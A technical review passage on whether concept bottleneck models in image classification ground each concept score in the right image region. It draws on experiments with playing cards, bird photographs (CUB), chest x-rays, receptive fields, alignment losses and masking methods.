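LRP maps showed how much each concept score relied on the card its concept named, measured as that card's share of the positive relevance on all three cards. An even spread would give each card 33%. For most concepts in the first two versions, the named card's share was between 70% and 80%. In an otherwise identical network trained without concept labels, it was only about 30% to 40%. An ordinary CBM can therefore learn to use mostly the right evidence without any change to its design or training objective.

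In the class-level version, most concepts had a low share, although concept accuracy was 99.98%, slightly higher than in the other two versions. The two of hearts and the four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, so their labels are identical in every image, and training on these labels could not teach the network which card is which.

Only two concepts in this version, the four of clubs and the four of spades, clearly had the right maps. Furby and colleagues explain that the four of clubs appears in two different hands, which makes its own pixels easier to single out. The four of spades also appears in two hands. But the five of diamonds appears in three, more than any other card, and in the pair hand its map highlighted the five of clubs. Appearing with different cards seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right evidence. With only six hands, the model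 can still identify all three cards by recognising the hand.

In the random version, by contrast, there are 22,100 possible sets of three cards, and each card appears in about 400 training images alongside many different cards. Some correlation between cards is harmless, however. The straight flushes in the second version use only 48 different sets, yet the maps for that version were about as good as those for random cards.

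LRP has the weaknesses of other saliency methods, but these are unlikely to explain this contrast, because Furby and colleagues applied LRP to the same kind of network each time. A more serious gap is that they measured relevance only on the cards, not on the background. They also didn't run the simple check of covering a card or swapping it for another.

A score can rely mainly on the right card and still carry information about other cards, and the maps reveal little of that information. In the class-level version, the map for the four of clubs was right, but the score for that card also accurately predicted whether the six and nine of diamonds were present.

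The results for chest x-rays are mixed. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 x-rays labelled for 14 observations, and treated 13 of these as concepts. Some of the training labels are wrong because a program extracted them from radiologists' reports. For comparison, the team made class-level versions of the dataset by keeping only the x-rays with the most common combination of three, four or five findings.

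The maps for different findings in an x-ray looked much alike in the class-level versions but differed with instance-level labels. In one example with instance-level labels, the maps for collapsed lung tissue and for fluid around the lungs fell mostly within radiologists' outlines. The map for an enlarged heart covered part of the correct area. The map for support devices missed the device, though the network had also failed to detect it.

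On average, however, even for the best finding, just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the radiologists' outlines. For some findings, such as lung opacity, the class-level networks did better. Furby and colleagues suggest that those networks use the same area for every finding, so the map looks right for whichever finding is located there. They also found that positive and negative relevance fell inside the outlines in almost equal proportions, so the maps do not clearly distinguish evidence for a finding from evidence against it. The x-ray results therefore support instance-level labels much less strongly than the card results do.

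### What better labels can and cannot fix

CUB's instance-level labels are noisy because each comes from a single worker who was not a bird expert. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends majority voting because the labels are so noisy that voting improves performance, but adds that voting can harm fairness.

Label noise can sharply lower the accuracy of CBMs. In experiments with artificial errors in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 10% noise lowered accuracy on CUB by 16.6%, and 30% noise lowered it by 51%. Errors in the concept labels caused nearly all of the drop. On another dataset, AwA2, 30% noise lowered accuracy by only 9.4%, so the effect depends heavily on the data.

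A network's predictions can be less noisy than the labels it was trained on. Saralajew and colleagues' CBM, trained on per-image annotations, agreed with 80.0% of the per-image annotations in the test set but with 84.1% of the class-level labels, which were not used in its training. Low concept accuracy after training on per-image annotations is therefore partly due to noise in the test labels. A developer who chose between the two kinds of label by concept accuracy would choose class-level labels, which a model can predict by identifying the species and looking up its concepts.

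A different training loss can also reduce the damage. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) added more errors to CUB labels where the annotators had been less certain. Replacing the standard loss with one based on preference optimisation raised a CBM's species accuracy from 73.3% to 79.3%. This gain may not mean better grounding, because a model can also limit the effect of noise by recognising the species, as random errors average out over a species' photographs.

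An easier change is to stop training on attributes that the photograph doesn't show. Koh and colleagues used CUB's visibility records when they simulated user corrections, but not in training. With this change, a predictor would no longer be trained to give a colour for a tail outside the frame. But as the invented tail example shows, it still wouldn't be trained to use the tail rather than the head when both are visible.

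To learn each concept from the right body part, a predictor needs training images of birds with unusual combinations of head and tail features. Per-image labels can preserve these combinations, for example in young birds or the less common sex, whereas a majority vote erases them. But if every bird with a blue forehead also has a blue crown, even perfect annotators will give the two concepts identical labels. Separating them requires new images, such as generated birds with one attribute changed, or a training signal that directs the network to the relevant part of the image.

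## How much do network design and the training procedure matter?

With class-level labels, a predictor can lower its training loss by scoring "black leg" from the head, but only if information from the head reaches that score. A standard CBM does nothing to block that information.

### How distant evidence reaches a concept score

In a convolutional network, each first-layer feature depends on a few neighbouring pixels, and each later layer combines neighbouring features from the layer before. The area of the photograph that can affect a feature, called its receptive field, therefore grows with each layer. In ResNet18 and ResNet50, two common backbones for CBMs, the receptive field covers most or all of the photograph by the last convolutional layer, so a feature at the leg's position can also reflect the head.

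Most CBMs next average the last feature map over all its positions and predict every concept from the resulting vector. Huang and colleagues suspect that this average pooling causes misplaced evidence, because it mixes features from different parts of the image. The arithmetic shows how that could happen. If z_p is the feature vector at position p, N is the number of positions and w_i holds the weights for concept i, the score before squashing is

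w_i · (1/N) Σ_p z_p = (1/N) Σ_p (w_i · z_p).

Each position has equal weight. On a 7 by 7 grid, a leg that fills one cell supplies one of 49 terms, so a moderate response across the rest of the bird can easily outweigh it.

Because all concepts share this vector, training also favours features that help predict many concepts. A feature that recognises blue jays helps predict all 112 concepts, while one that detects leg colour helps with only a few.

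Joint training can also lead a concept predictor to use the wrong evidence, because the concept scores are trained partly to reduce the label error. If head features make the "black leg" score more useful for telling species apart, training can increase their influence on that score, even if they are unrelated to legs.

### What happens when each score sees only a small patch?

Saralajew and colleagues compared several of these design choices within one type of network. At each position in the image, the network computes a feature vector for every concept and measures its cosine similarity to a learned vector for that concept. The highest similarity becomes the concept score. The backbone is either ResNet50 or a BagNet, whose features each depend only on a square patch 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide. These patches cover about 2.2%, 0.6% and 0.2% of a 224×224-pixel image.

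After training, the researchers froze the concept scores and fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from them. The probe's accuracy indicates how much species information the scores contain. The table gives results, in percentages, with class-level labels. AUROC measures how well the scores rank present concepts above absent ones, and 50 is chance. "Separate" means each concept has its own layers on top of the shared backbone.

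| Backbone | Concept layers | Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUROC | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8 | 92.9 | 72.1 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4 | 83.2 | 42.8 |
| BagNet-17 | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0 | 80.0 | 32.0 |
| BagNet-9 | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2 | 74.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5 | 84.0 | 64.7 |
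| BagNet-33 | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2 | 70.5 | 20.6 |
| BagNet-33 | Separate | Joint | 70.6 | 72.4 | 55.0 |

Shrinking the receptive field has the largest effect. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from beyond a local patch. Replacing ResNet50 with BagNet-33 removes 29 of the 72 percentage points of species accuracy, which is less than half. Their conclusion holds only if one counts from the 37.5% that a classifier reached using the concepts people had recorded, because the replacement then removes 29 of roughly 35 points.

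Some of the lost information was probably legitimate. A wing or belly can be much wider than 33 pixels, so a small patch excludes part of the concept's own region. Saralajew and colleagues note that very small patches are too small to judge shapes, patterns and colours spread over several parts. The number of wrong concepts per photograph rises from about five with ResNet50 to eleven with BagNet-33 and 27 with BagNet-9. Since every species has a different list of concepts, these errors would make the species harder to identify even if all the scores were grounded. The probe alone cannot show how much of its loss comes from removing proxy cues and how much from hiding real evidence.

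The ResNet50 result shows that removing average pooling is not enough to keep species information out of the scores. This network takes the highest similarity instead of an average, yet the probe still identifies 72% of species from its scores. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 slightly raised the probe's accuracy, to 72.6% for ResNet50 and 46.0% for BagNet-33, so the information does not depend on small differences in the scores.

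### Joint training and shared layers

With BagNet-33, joint training raises the probe's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The gain in species accuracy cannot come from better concept prediction, so the species-label loss must have pushed the concept scores towards features that separate species but do not match the concept labels.

The loss of concept accuracy is severe, since always predicting "absent" would score about 80%. AUROC, which does not depend on a cut-off, also fell, from 83.2 to 72.4, so joint training did not merely shift the scores relative to the cut-off.

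Joint training does not lower concept accuracy in this way in ordinary CBMs. Koh and colleagues found about the same concept error with all three training methods, and the jointly trained ResNet18 model that Saralajew and colleagues audited reached about 95% concept accuracy. This is probably because a network that can use the whole bird can reduce both errors by recognising the species. A network limited to small patches recognises species less well, so reducing the two errors requires its scores to represent different things. The outcome should also depend on λ, the weight of the concept error. High concept accuracy after joint training therefore does not show that the label error had no effect on which evidence the network uses.

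Sharing layers lowered the probe's accuracy from 72% to 65% with ResNet50 and from 43% to 21% with BagNet-33, the opposite of what the theory of shared features would suggest. Concept accuracy fell too. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the cosine scores. A single feature vector can point in nearly the same direction as two concept vectors only if those two are close to each other, so "black wing" and "striped wing" compete when both are visible in one patch. Standard CBMs do not use cosine scores, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether sharing layers makes their scores less grounded.

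An ordinary score is a dot product,

s_i = ‖w_i‖ ‖g‖ cos θ_i,

where g is the shared feature vector and θ_i is its angle to w_i. A longer g makes every score more extreme at once. In a standard CBM, Saralajew and colleagues found a correlation of 0.575 between the length of g and the number of concepts with saturated scores. When they fixed the lengths of both vectors, species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy only fell from 82.8% to 81.6%. They infer that the length carries species information.

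This inference probably does not explain the whole collapse, because the ResNet50 network in the table also ignores length and still supports 72% species accuracy. The label predictor in that experiment may have been hard to train on scores limited to between −1 and 1. The CBM was also weak, with a concept accuracy only slightly above what it would get by answering "absent" every time.

Saralajew and colleagues caution that their grid does not cover every combination of choices. The table has no jointly trained ResNet50, for example, so they did not measure how joint training affects a network with a wide receptive field. Replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet may also change more than the receptive field. They therefore treat the results as evidence about where species information enters the scores, and do not calculate exactly how much each cause contributes to an ordinary CBM's accuracy.

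### A traceable score can still come from the wrong place

A small receptive field does let a user trace each score to a single patch. If the patch for "black tail" shows an eye, the user knows that the score is not based on the tail.

But that patch can be anywhere in the image, and with class-level labels it was often on the head, even for concepts about other parts. BagNet-33's scores contain about as much species information as people's own records of the concepts do, but this doesn't show where the information comes from.

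For the same reason, a network of this kind can violate locality as Raman and colleagues define it. If someone changes only the head, so that a patch there matches the "black tail" vector better than any other patch, the score for "black tail" rises even though the tail, the concept's local region, is unchanged. To satisfy the definition, the network would also have to compute each concept's score only from patches in the right place.

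*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) builds that restriction into the connections between parts and concepts. The model computes one vector for each of 12 body parts by taking a weighted average of features from different positions in the image. A fixed table assigns each of 293 CUB attributes to one part, so a wing-colour score can use only the "wing" vector, however the model is trained. Another 19 attributes, which describe size and overall shape, use a vector for the whole bird.

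This guarantee applies to the vectors, but naming a vector "wing" does not make it represent the wing. Ramachandram gave each part a preferred area of the image, based on its average position in annotated photographs. This kept the parts' attention from collapsing onto one location but did not reliably place it on the right anatomy. The guarantee has a second gap because the features come from DINOv3, a vision transformer, which exchanges information among all patches of an image. A feature at the wing may therefore already contain information about the head before the fixed table is applied.

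### Does a deeper network look further afield?

Raman and colleagues tested networks of different sizes on their synthetic images of triangles and squares. They measured locality leakage, the largest change in a concept score that altering pixels outside the concept's region can cause. Leakage rose as they increased the number of convolutional layers from three to seven, but the deeper networks also had wider layers, more parameters and larger receptive fields, so any of these differences could have caused the increase.

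They therefore ran two further comparisons. In the first, every network had about 2.68 million parameters, so deeper networks had narrower layers. In the second, all networks had the same receptive field. Locality leakage rose with depth in both comparisons. In the second, it jumped from below 0.8 with six layers to 1.0 with seven.

Depth best explains these results. Leakage rose with depth whether the layers became wider or narrower, so width cannot account for both increases. Raman and colleagues suggest that developers who need a larger concept predictor should widen it before adding layers.

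Fully connected networks, in which every first-layer unit receives the whole image, did not show the same pattern. The table shows their locality leakage and how much it varied between runs.

| Hidden layers | 5 units per layer | 10 units per layer | 15 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 ± 0.32 | 0.80 ± 0.28 | 0.97 ± 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.57 ± 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.49 ± 0.40 | 0.74 ± 0.19 | 0.74 ± 0.09 |

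With one hidden layer, leakage rises with width, but adding layers has no consistent effect. Raman and colleagues suggest that layers this narrow compress the information passing through them. With three runs per network and this much variation, most of the differences could also be due to chance. The advice to prefer width is hard to apply to these networks because the widest single-layer network has the highest leakage in the table.

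It is also unclear why depth matters in convolutional networks. Raman and colleagues suspect that deeper networks memorise more irrelevant features. Alternatively, each added layer may amplify small disturbances, and leakage would then rise even if the network used only the right shape in ordinary images. Comparing networks of different depths on photographs with masked or swapped parts would help decide between these explanations.

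### Generic remedies on the synthetic data

Raman and colleagues also tried several standard ways of making networks more robust, mostly on the seven-layer network, which had the most leakage.

| Measure | Effect on locality leakage | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping training early | Lower after fewer epochs | Also lower, with no stopping point that combined low leakage and high accuracy |
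| Weight decay, which penalises large weights | Lower with stronger penalties | Also lower |
| Adversarial training | No setting reduced it | Lower when the penalty had a large weight |
| Residual connection | Still 1.0 | Remained perfect |
| Independent instead of joint training | Still 1.0 | Remained perfect |

Early stopping and weight decay reduced leakage only by making the network worse at its task. When a network has learned little, its scores are hard to raise or lower, so lower leakage at lower accuracy is not an improvement in grounding.

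The other three failures are less informative than they seem, because every image in these data has the same task label. The residual connection is an extra, unnamed concept that can store any other information the label predictor needs, so that the named concepts do not have to, but predicting a constant label requires no such information. For the same reason, joint and independent training can hardly differ here. These experiments show that leakage can be high without any influence from the label, but they do not test whether a residual connection or independent training helps when labels vary, as they do on CUB.

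Adversarial training has a related problem. Raman and colleagues added small changes to the whole image, chosen to increase the loss, and penalised the resulting change in the predicted label. The penalty was

α × cross-entropy(f(g(x + εδ)), f(g(x))),

where δ is the direction of the change, ε its size and α the weight of the penalty. They varied ε from 0.01 to 0.25 and α from 0.1 to 1. In shallow networks leakage even increased, and in deep ones it stayed at 0.8 or above. But the penalty compares labels, not concept scores. A label predictor that always gives the same label satisfies it however much the concept scores change. A fairer test would alter only the pixels outside a concept's region and penalise changes in that concept's score.

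Raman and colleagues tested pruning, which removes the smallest weights, by removing between 25% and 95% of the weights. In small networks trained on few concepts, this reduced leakage without reducing accuracy. In larger networks, accuracy fell before leakage did, and on CUB and COCO it fell by a large amount.

They also tested a two-step procedure that trains the concept predictor alone, then both parts jointly at a fifth of the learning rate. This did not reduce leakage on the shapes or make scores on CUB or COCO depend more on the named part. Ramachandram, by contrast, reports that a similar procedure was essential. After ten epochs without the label error, the part of the model that locates the bird and its body parts continued training at a tenth of the classifier's learning rate. Without this reduction, the component that separates bird from background collapsed to an almost uniform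 map as the classifier learned shortcuts.

The two findings are compatible because a low learning rate preserves what the model learned in the first stage. Ramachandram's first stage included training signals for where the bird and its parts are, which made its results worth preserving. The first stage that Raman and colleagues tested used only concept labels, which do not specify where the evidence should come from.

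## Can a training objective tie each concept to its own region?

Concept labels specify whether a bird has black legs, but not where its legs are. Several groups have therefore added location information to training, such as a loss on the maps behind the concept scores or a fixed assignment of concepts to body parts. These additions can move a model's maps to the named parts with little or no loss of species accuracy. It is harder to show that the scores depend on those parts alone, because the features at the leg's position may already contain information about the head.

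### Prototypes in place of average pooling

Huang and colleagues blamed average pooling for misplaced evidence, so they replaced it with 2,000 part prototypes. A prototype is a learned vector meant to represent the appearance of one part, such as a dark, curved beak. The idea comes from ProtoPNet, a network that classifies images by comparing their parts with learned examples. The new model scores a concept c in three steps:

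1. It compares each prototype v_j with the feature vector z_p at every position p of the last feature map. The similarities form a map for that prototype.
2. It keeps the highest similarity, a_j = max_p sim(z_p, v_j), which indicates how clearly the part appears anywhere in the image.
3. It adds up these values with learned weights, so the score before squashing is Σ_j w_cj a_j.

The label predictor then uses the concept scores as usual. Huang and colleagues show where the evidence for a concept lies by averaging the maps of the ten prototypes with the largest positive weights for that concept.

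As with Grad-CAM, such a map is informative only if the last feature map is aligned with the photograph. The concept must also rely on prototypes of the right part. The researchers added three losses to encourage both.

### The three alignment losses

Cross-layer alignment makes the layout of the last feature map resemble that of a shallow layer. It turns the comparison that Huang, Xue and colleagues used to measure alignment between layers into a loss:

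L_CLA = (1/E) Σ_e ‖φ(deep_e) − φ(shallow_e)‖²

Here φ is the table of similarities between positions, and e is the scale. Huang and colleagues used two scales, single positions and 2-by-2 windows, because a bird's two eyes should look alike at the smaller scale, while its head and wing should look different at the larger one. The loss treats the shallow similarities as fixed targets.

Cross-image alignment uses the fact that flipping a photograph should flip its feature map. If F(x) is the last feature map and A is a flip or rotation, then

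L_CIA = ‖F(A(x)) − A(F(x))‖².

The second term is held fixed during training. Otherwise the network could bring the loss to zero by making every feature zero.

Prediction alignment concerns the concepts themselves. Huang and colleagues sorted them into T = 10 groups, each about one region of the bird. They then computed the centre k_c(x) of each concept's map, which is the average position weighted by the map's values. The loss has two terms:

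L_grp = (1/T) Σ_i Σ_{c, c′ in group i} ‖k_c(x) − k_c′(x)‖²

L_div = −(1/T²) Σ_{i≠j} Σ_{c in group i, c′ in group j} ‖k_c(x) − k_c′(x)‖²

The first term makes the maps of concepts about the same region more similar, and the second makes the maps of concepts about different regions less similar. The total loss is the sum of the concept error, the label error and the three alignment losses.

None of these losses uses annotated part positions, but the grouping requires someone to specify that "black wing" and "striped wing" concern the same part. Huang and colleagues also used CUB's bounding boxes to crop each photograph to the bird.

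The groups specify which concepts belong together but not which region each group belongs to. Suppose the maps for all wing concepts centred on the tail, and those for all tail concepts centred on the wing. If the two groups were equally large, the prediction alignment loss would be the same as for the correct arrangement. Only the concept error could be lower for the correct arrangement, and it would not necessarily be lower with the class-level labels the researchers used.

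L_div can also pull maps away from the right place. Because it squares the distances, it is lowest when the groups sit in opposite corners of the image, whereas a bird's forehead, crown and beak are next to each other. (Both points follow from the formulas and are not in the paper.)

### How much does each step add?

The table shows the concept trustworthiness score, the percentage of maps that peak near the named part, as Huang and colleagues added each step. The averages over all eight backbones are calculated from their scores.

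| Model | Score, ResNet18 | Species accuracy, ResNet18 | Average score, eight backbones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla CBM | 22.6 | 77.2 | 18.9 |
| Prototypes | 44.6 | 77.2 | 40.7 |
| + cross-layer alignment | 51.2 | 77.8 | 45.2 |
| + prediction alignment | 57.6 | 77.9 | 55.2 |
| + cross-image alignment | 62.8 | 78.6 | 59.1 |

Species accuracy did not suffer. With all three losses, it was almost the same as the 78.8% of a ResNet18 without concepts.

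The first step raised the ResNet18 score by 22 points, nearly doubling it, but some of that gain may reflect a better way of drawing maps, because the vanilla CBM's maps come from Grad-CAM++ and the new model's come from its own prototypes. Removing average pooling also does not always give better-placed maps than existing CBMs have. On DenseNet121, a post-hoc CBM with Grad-CAM++ maps scored 46.4, slightly above the 45.9 of the prototypes alone.

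The later steps are easier to compare because they all use prototype maps. Prediction alignment helped most, with an average gain of 10 points, compared with about 4 for each of the other two losses. It is also the closest to the benchmark, because it acts on the same averaged maps whose peaks the benchmark checks.

The maps still improved. A model that looked only at the head would score at most about 35 on this benchmark, by the earlier estimate for concepts about each part. A score of 62.8 means that the maps highlight different parts for different concepts.

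A bigger concern is that each map shows only ten prototypes, while the concept score adds up all 2,000. If the ten largest weights were 0.5 each and the other 1,990 averaged 0.01, the ten would total 5 and the others 19.9, about four times as much. The maps could then be well placed even if much of the score came from other parts. Huang and colleagues do not report how much of the score comes from the ten prototypes.

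### The patch-drop test

To check the scores themselves, Huang and colleagues set the pixels of the named part to zero and measured how far concept accuracy fell. They did this for all ten concept groups, using CUB's part positions and bird outlines to find the pixels. They compared the full model with the prototype model that lacks the three alignment losses.

Before the removal, the two models had similar concept accuracy. Afterwards, the full model's accuracy fell significantly. The researchers conclude that the training losses make more of the concepts depend on the right region.

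This is better evidence than the position of a peak, and using the same removals for both models controls for how much of the bird is missing.

However, the main results do not include a control in which an unrelated part is removed. The larger drop could therefore also mean that the alignment losses made the network more sensitive to black patches in general, the problem Jain and colleagues found in ordinary image classifiers.

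### Sharper maps and better-placed maps

A loss can make a concept's map more concentrated without moving it. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Concepts*, multiply each concept map by a circular mask centred on the map's own peak. The mask starts out covering the whole image and shrinks during training, and a loss penalises any activation that the mask removes:

L_mask = mean of (map − mask × map)²

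If the map for "black tail" peaks on the head, this loss concentrates it on the head. Nothing in the formula favours the tail.

On CUB, Wan and colleagues measured how much each map differed from one concentrated around the annotated part. This error fell from 6.89 to 0.96, and 20 participants gave the explanations a satisfaction score of 0.317, up from 0.153. But the error can fall just because activation in the wrong places decreases, even if the peak stays where it was. The researchers acknowledge that the method may struggle with fine-grained data and spurious correlations, both of which CUB has. They also trained mostly on machine-generated concept labels, so the method was not designed around human annotations like CUB's.

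### Assigning concepts to parts in advance

Ramachandram supplies the missing information about location directly. In the part-factorized model, whose fixed table ties each body-part concept to one of 12 part vectors, each vector averages features over a 32 by 32 grid of patches. The weight that part p gives to patch n depends on three terms:

S_pn = (q_p · k_n)/√d + log(g_n + ε) − ‖position_n − μ_p‖²/(2σ_p²)

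The first term is ordinary attention, which measures how well the patch's features k_n match the part's query q_p, scaled by the number of features d. The second is a foreground gate. A small network estimates the probability g_n that the patch is on the bird, and a value near zero almost removes the patch from the average (ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero). The third is a spatial prior, which lowers the weight of patches far from the part's preferred position μ_p. The spread σ_p determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. A softmax over the patches turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1.

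Without the spatial prior, the part queries would be interchangeable. If the "beak" and "tail" queries were swapped, training could compensate and reach the same loss, so the loss would not tie either query to a particular part.

The prior alone does not place the queries on the right parts, so Ramachandram added an alignment loss that pulls the centre of each part's attention towards the part's annotated position. The table shows results for different numbers of training images contributing to this loss. Localization counts as correct if the patch with the most attention is within one patch of the annotated position.

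| Images with part positions in the alignment loss | Correct localization | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 269 | 65.6% | 88.8% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Localization reaches three-quarters of its highest value with 27 images. A patch chosen at random from the whole grid would be correct about 1% of the time (9 of 1,024 patches). The model without alignment does better than that but still misses most parts.

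According to the abstract, species accuracy without any part positions is within a point of the fully supervised model's, but in the results it is about 2.5 points lower. This discrepancy does not weaken the case for alignment, because alignment raises accuracy.

These runs do not need bounding boxes, because Ramachandram trained the foreground gate with a rough outline of the bird computed from patterns in the image features. With boxes instead, correct localization was only 52.2%, even when every training image had part positions. Ramachandram suggests that the computed outline fits the bird more tightly than a rectangle does. All these runs also use instance-level concept labels and give less weight to annotations that the crowd workers were unsure about, so the model avoids some of the problems of class-level labels.

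*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models* also shows that an attention map can be well placed when the concept score is doubtful. In a photograph of a Lazuli Bunting, the model attends to the bird's blue plumage and predicts blue for the forehead, back, throat, nape and crown, each with a probability of about 1. CUB's labels give other colours for all five parts. Ramachandram attributes the conflict to the labels or to the vocabulary of colours, but in other photographs the model confidently predicts the wrong colour while attending to the right part.

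When Ramachandram froze the concept scores before training the label predictor, instead of training the two jointly, species accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.1% and correct localization fell from 70.8% to 64.2%. But the scores matched the concept labels better and contained less information about the species. Replacing half of the concept scores with random values almost destroyed this model's accuracy but barely affected the jointly trained model. The jointly trained scores evidently contain considerable species information, even though that model's attention is more often on the right part.

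*Towards Cognitively Plausible Concept Learning* (NeurIPS 2025) presents GroundedCBM, which also builds in anatomical knowledge. An attention module restricts each concept to plausible regions of the bird, and a graph network then models relationships between concepts. The abstract reports that GroundedCBM improves concept accuracy on CUB and closes over 60% of the gap in species accuracy to a comparable network without concepts.

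Neither result measures grounding, since a model can also raise both figures by recognising the species. The graph network also works against locality. If it passes information from "black head" to "black tail", the tail score can depend on the head even when the attention module selects only the tail. This connection may improve accuracy because the two concepts tend to occur together.

### What do the features at the right place contain?

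All of these models select positions in a feature map that a backbone has already computed from the whole image. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) call this late masking in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*. In early masking, the network receives only the selected part of the image, so nothing outside that part can affect the features.

One experiment compared late masking with early masking on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the background that matches their type. Both networks used perfect masks of the birds, so neither could select the wrong place. On the hardest combinations of bird and background, accuracy was 84.0% with late masking and 97.2% with early masking. Late masking did not remove the background's influence, even with exactly the right positions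 selected, because the features at those positions already contained information about the background.

The same happens between parts of one bird. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, divided birds into parts and trained a simple classifier on the features of each part to predict the attributes of all parts. They then calculated part specificity, which is how much better the right part predicts an attribute than the other parts do:

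part specificity = average precision from the right part − average precision from the other parts

With DINOv3, the backbone of Ramachandram's model, part specificity on CUB was 0.019 with late masking, meaning that features from the wing predicted head attributes almost as well as features from the head did. Correlated plumage explains some of this, since a black wing is evidence for a black head. But it doesn't explain all of it, because early masking raised part specificity to 0.070 on the same data. On photographs of faces, whose attributes are less correlated, early masking raised it from 0.036 to 0.266.

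This result suggests that, in the part-factorized model, features collected at the wing can contain information about the colour of the head even when the alignment loss has placed the attention correctly. Ramachandram did not test whether the model uses this information, but the training losses do not prevent it from doing so.

Huang and colleagues' cross-image alignment also doesn't prevent features at one position from containing information from elsewhere in the image. Suppose each position in the feature map describes both the local plumage and the species. Flipping the photograph moves the plumage descriptions to the other side and leaves the species description the same everywhere. The feature map therefore flips exactly as the loss requires, even though the leg's position contains species information from the head. Saralajew and colleagues note more generally that such objectives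 encourage locality but don't guarantee it.

### Masking the image before scoring the concepts

Aniraj and colleagues built a model that applies early masking to concepts. Its first stage takes the whole image and divides the bird into parts. The second processes each part separately, with no exchange of information between parts, and uses the results to predict the attributes. Part specificity on CUB was 0.056 for the full model, compared with 0.035 for the first stage alone.

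Mean average precision for attribute prediction fell slightly on CUB, from 34.7 to 34.2, and more on faces, from 72.0 to 63.5. On chest x-rays, the AUROC fell from 87.6 to 81.0. The model also takes about twice as long to process an image.

Aniraj and colleagues recover the lost accuracy by adding the predictions of the two stages, which gives an AUROC of 88.4 on chest x-rays. They present this as a way to combine strictly local reasoning with high accuracy. But the first stage's prediction depends on the whole image, so the combined prediction does too. Only the second stage's prediction, with an AUROC of 81.0, is guaranteed to be unaffected by anything outside the mask.

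Even the second stage is not fully isolated, because the first stage uses the whole image to choose the masks. In principle, a mask's shape could convey information about the rest of the bird. The 2025 paper notes that some earlier methods could encode the class in their selection of pixels. Losses that favour coherent parts should make this harder.

### Prototypes that a user can inspect and correct

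Prototype-Grounded Concept Models (PGCMs) also mask the image first, but their main purpose is to let a user see what the model counts as evidence for a concept. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, use a segmentation network to cut the image into parts, such as hair, nose and lips. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype has an image and a list of concept probabilities, and the part takes on the concepts of the prototypes it resembles:

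P(concept c in part x) = Σ_j P(prototype j given x) × π_jc

Here π_jc is the probability of concept c listed for prototype j. Halfway through training, the method replaces each learned prototype with the nearest real image part. The model then computes everything about the prototype from that image, so the prototype cannot contain information that is absent from the image.

This produces a table that pairs pictures with concepts. If a picture of a smooth chin appears next to "beard", the user can correct the list of concepts or delete the prototype. Either change affects every later prediction that relies on that prototype, whereas a correction in an ordinary CBM affects only one image.

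Colamonaco and colleagues tested such corrections on pairs of colored handwritten digits. In training, they labeled 30% of the threes as ones and 30% of the fours as eights, so some prototypes learned the wrong concept. Deleting these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labeled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

The experiment shows that users can repair wrong labels when the pictures make the errors obvious, but not that they can detect a proxy cue. A network computes how closely a part resembles a prototype, and the picture doesn't show which features affect that score. A prototype of grey hair might match a new image because of colour, texture or lighting.

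On faces, masking at least limits the possible cues, since the model must score "pointy nose" from the segmented nose. Its concept accuracy, averaged equally over present and absent cases, was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for a standard CBM. The lower accuracy may come from hiding the rest of the face or from the limited number of prototypes.

On CUB, however, Colamonaco and colleagues skipped the segmentation and treated the whole image as one part. They used 350 prototypes for 200 species, fewer than two per species, and took the features from a network they had already trained to recognise species. The model could therefore match a new photograph to a prototype of its species and assign it all of that species' concepts, much like the species lookup described earlier. A user who inspected the prototype would see a blue jay next to "blue crown" and "black leg" and have no reason to correct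 either concept.

The accuracy figures cannot rule this out. The PGCM reached 90.0% concept accuracy and 63.4% species accuracy on CUB, compared with 89.9% and 63.6% for a standard CBM. The effect of one type of intervention also fits the lookup explanation. When a user corrects a concept, the model can exclude all prototypes that disagree with the correction, which often fixes other concepts too. This intervention helped most on CUB, where concepts are strongly correlated.

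### Which models were tested by changing the evidence?

The table compares the methods. Where it gives two values, the first is for the standard or unaligned version and the second for the new one.

| Work | Extra supervision | How localization is measured | Result | Accuracy | Test that removes or changes evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Concepts grouped by part, bird boxes for cropping | Map peak near the named part | 22.6% → 62.8% | Species: 77.2% → 78.6% | Named part blacked out |
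| Ramachandram | Concept-to-part table, part positions for 27 or more images | Attention peak within one patch of the part | 8.0% → 52.8% (27 images) or 70.4% (all) | Species: 86.4% → 88.5% or 88.9% | None |
| *Towards Cognitively Plausible Concept Learning* | Anatomical priors | No measure in the abstract | Higher concept accuracy | Over 60% of the gap in species accuracy closed | None in the abstract |
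| Colamonaco and colleagues | Segmentation, except on CUB | Users inspect prototypes | 92.8% → 97.8% concept accuracy after correcting prototypes (digits) | Species: 63.6% → 63.4% | Prototypes changed, but not test images |
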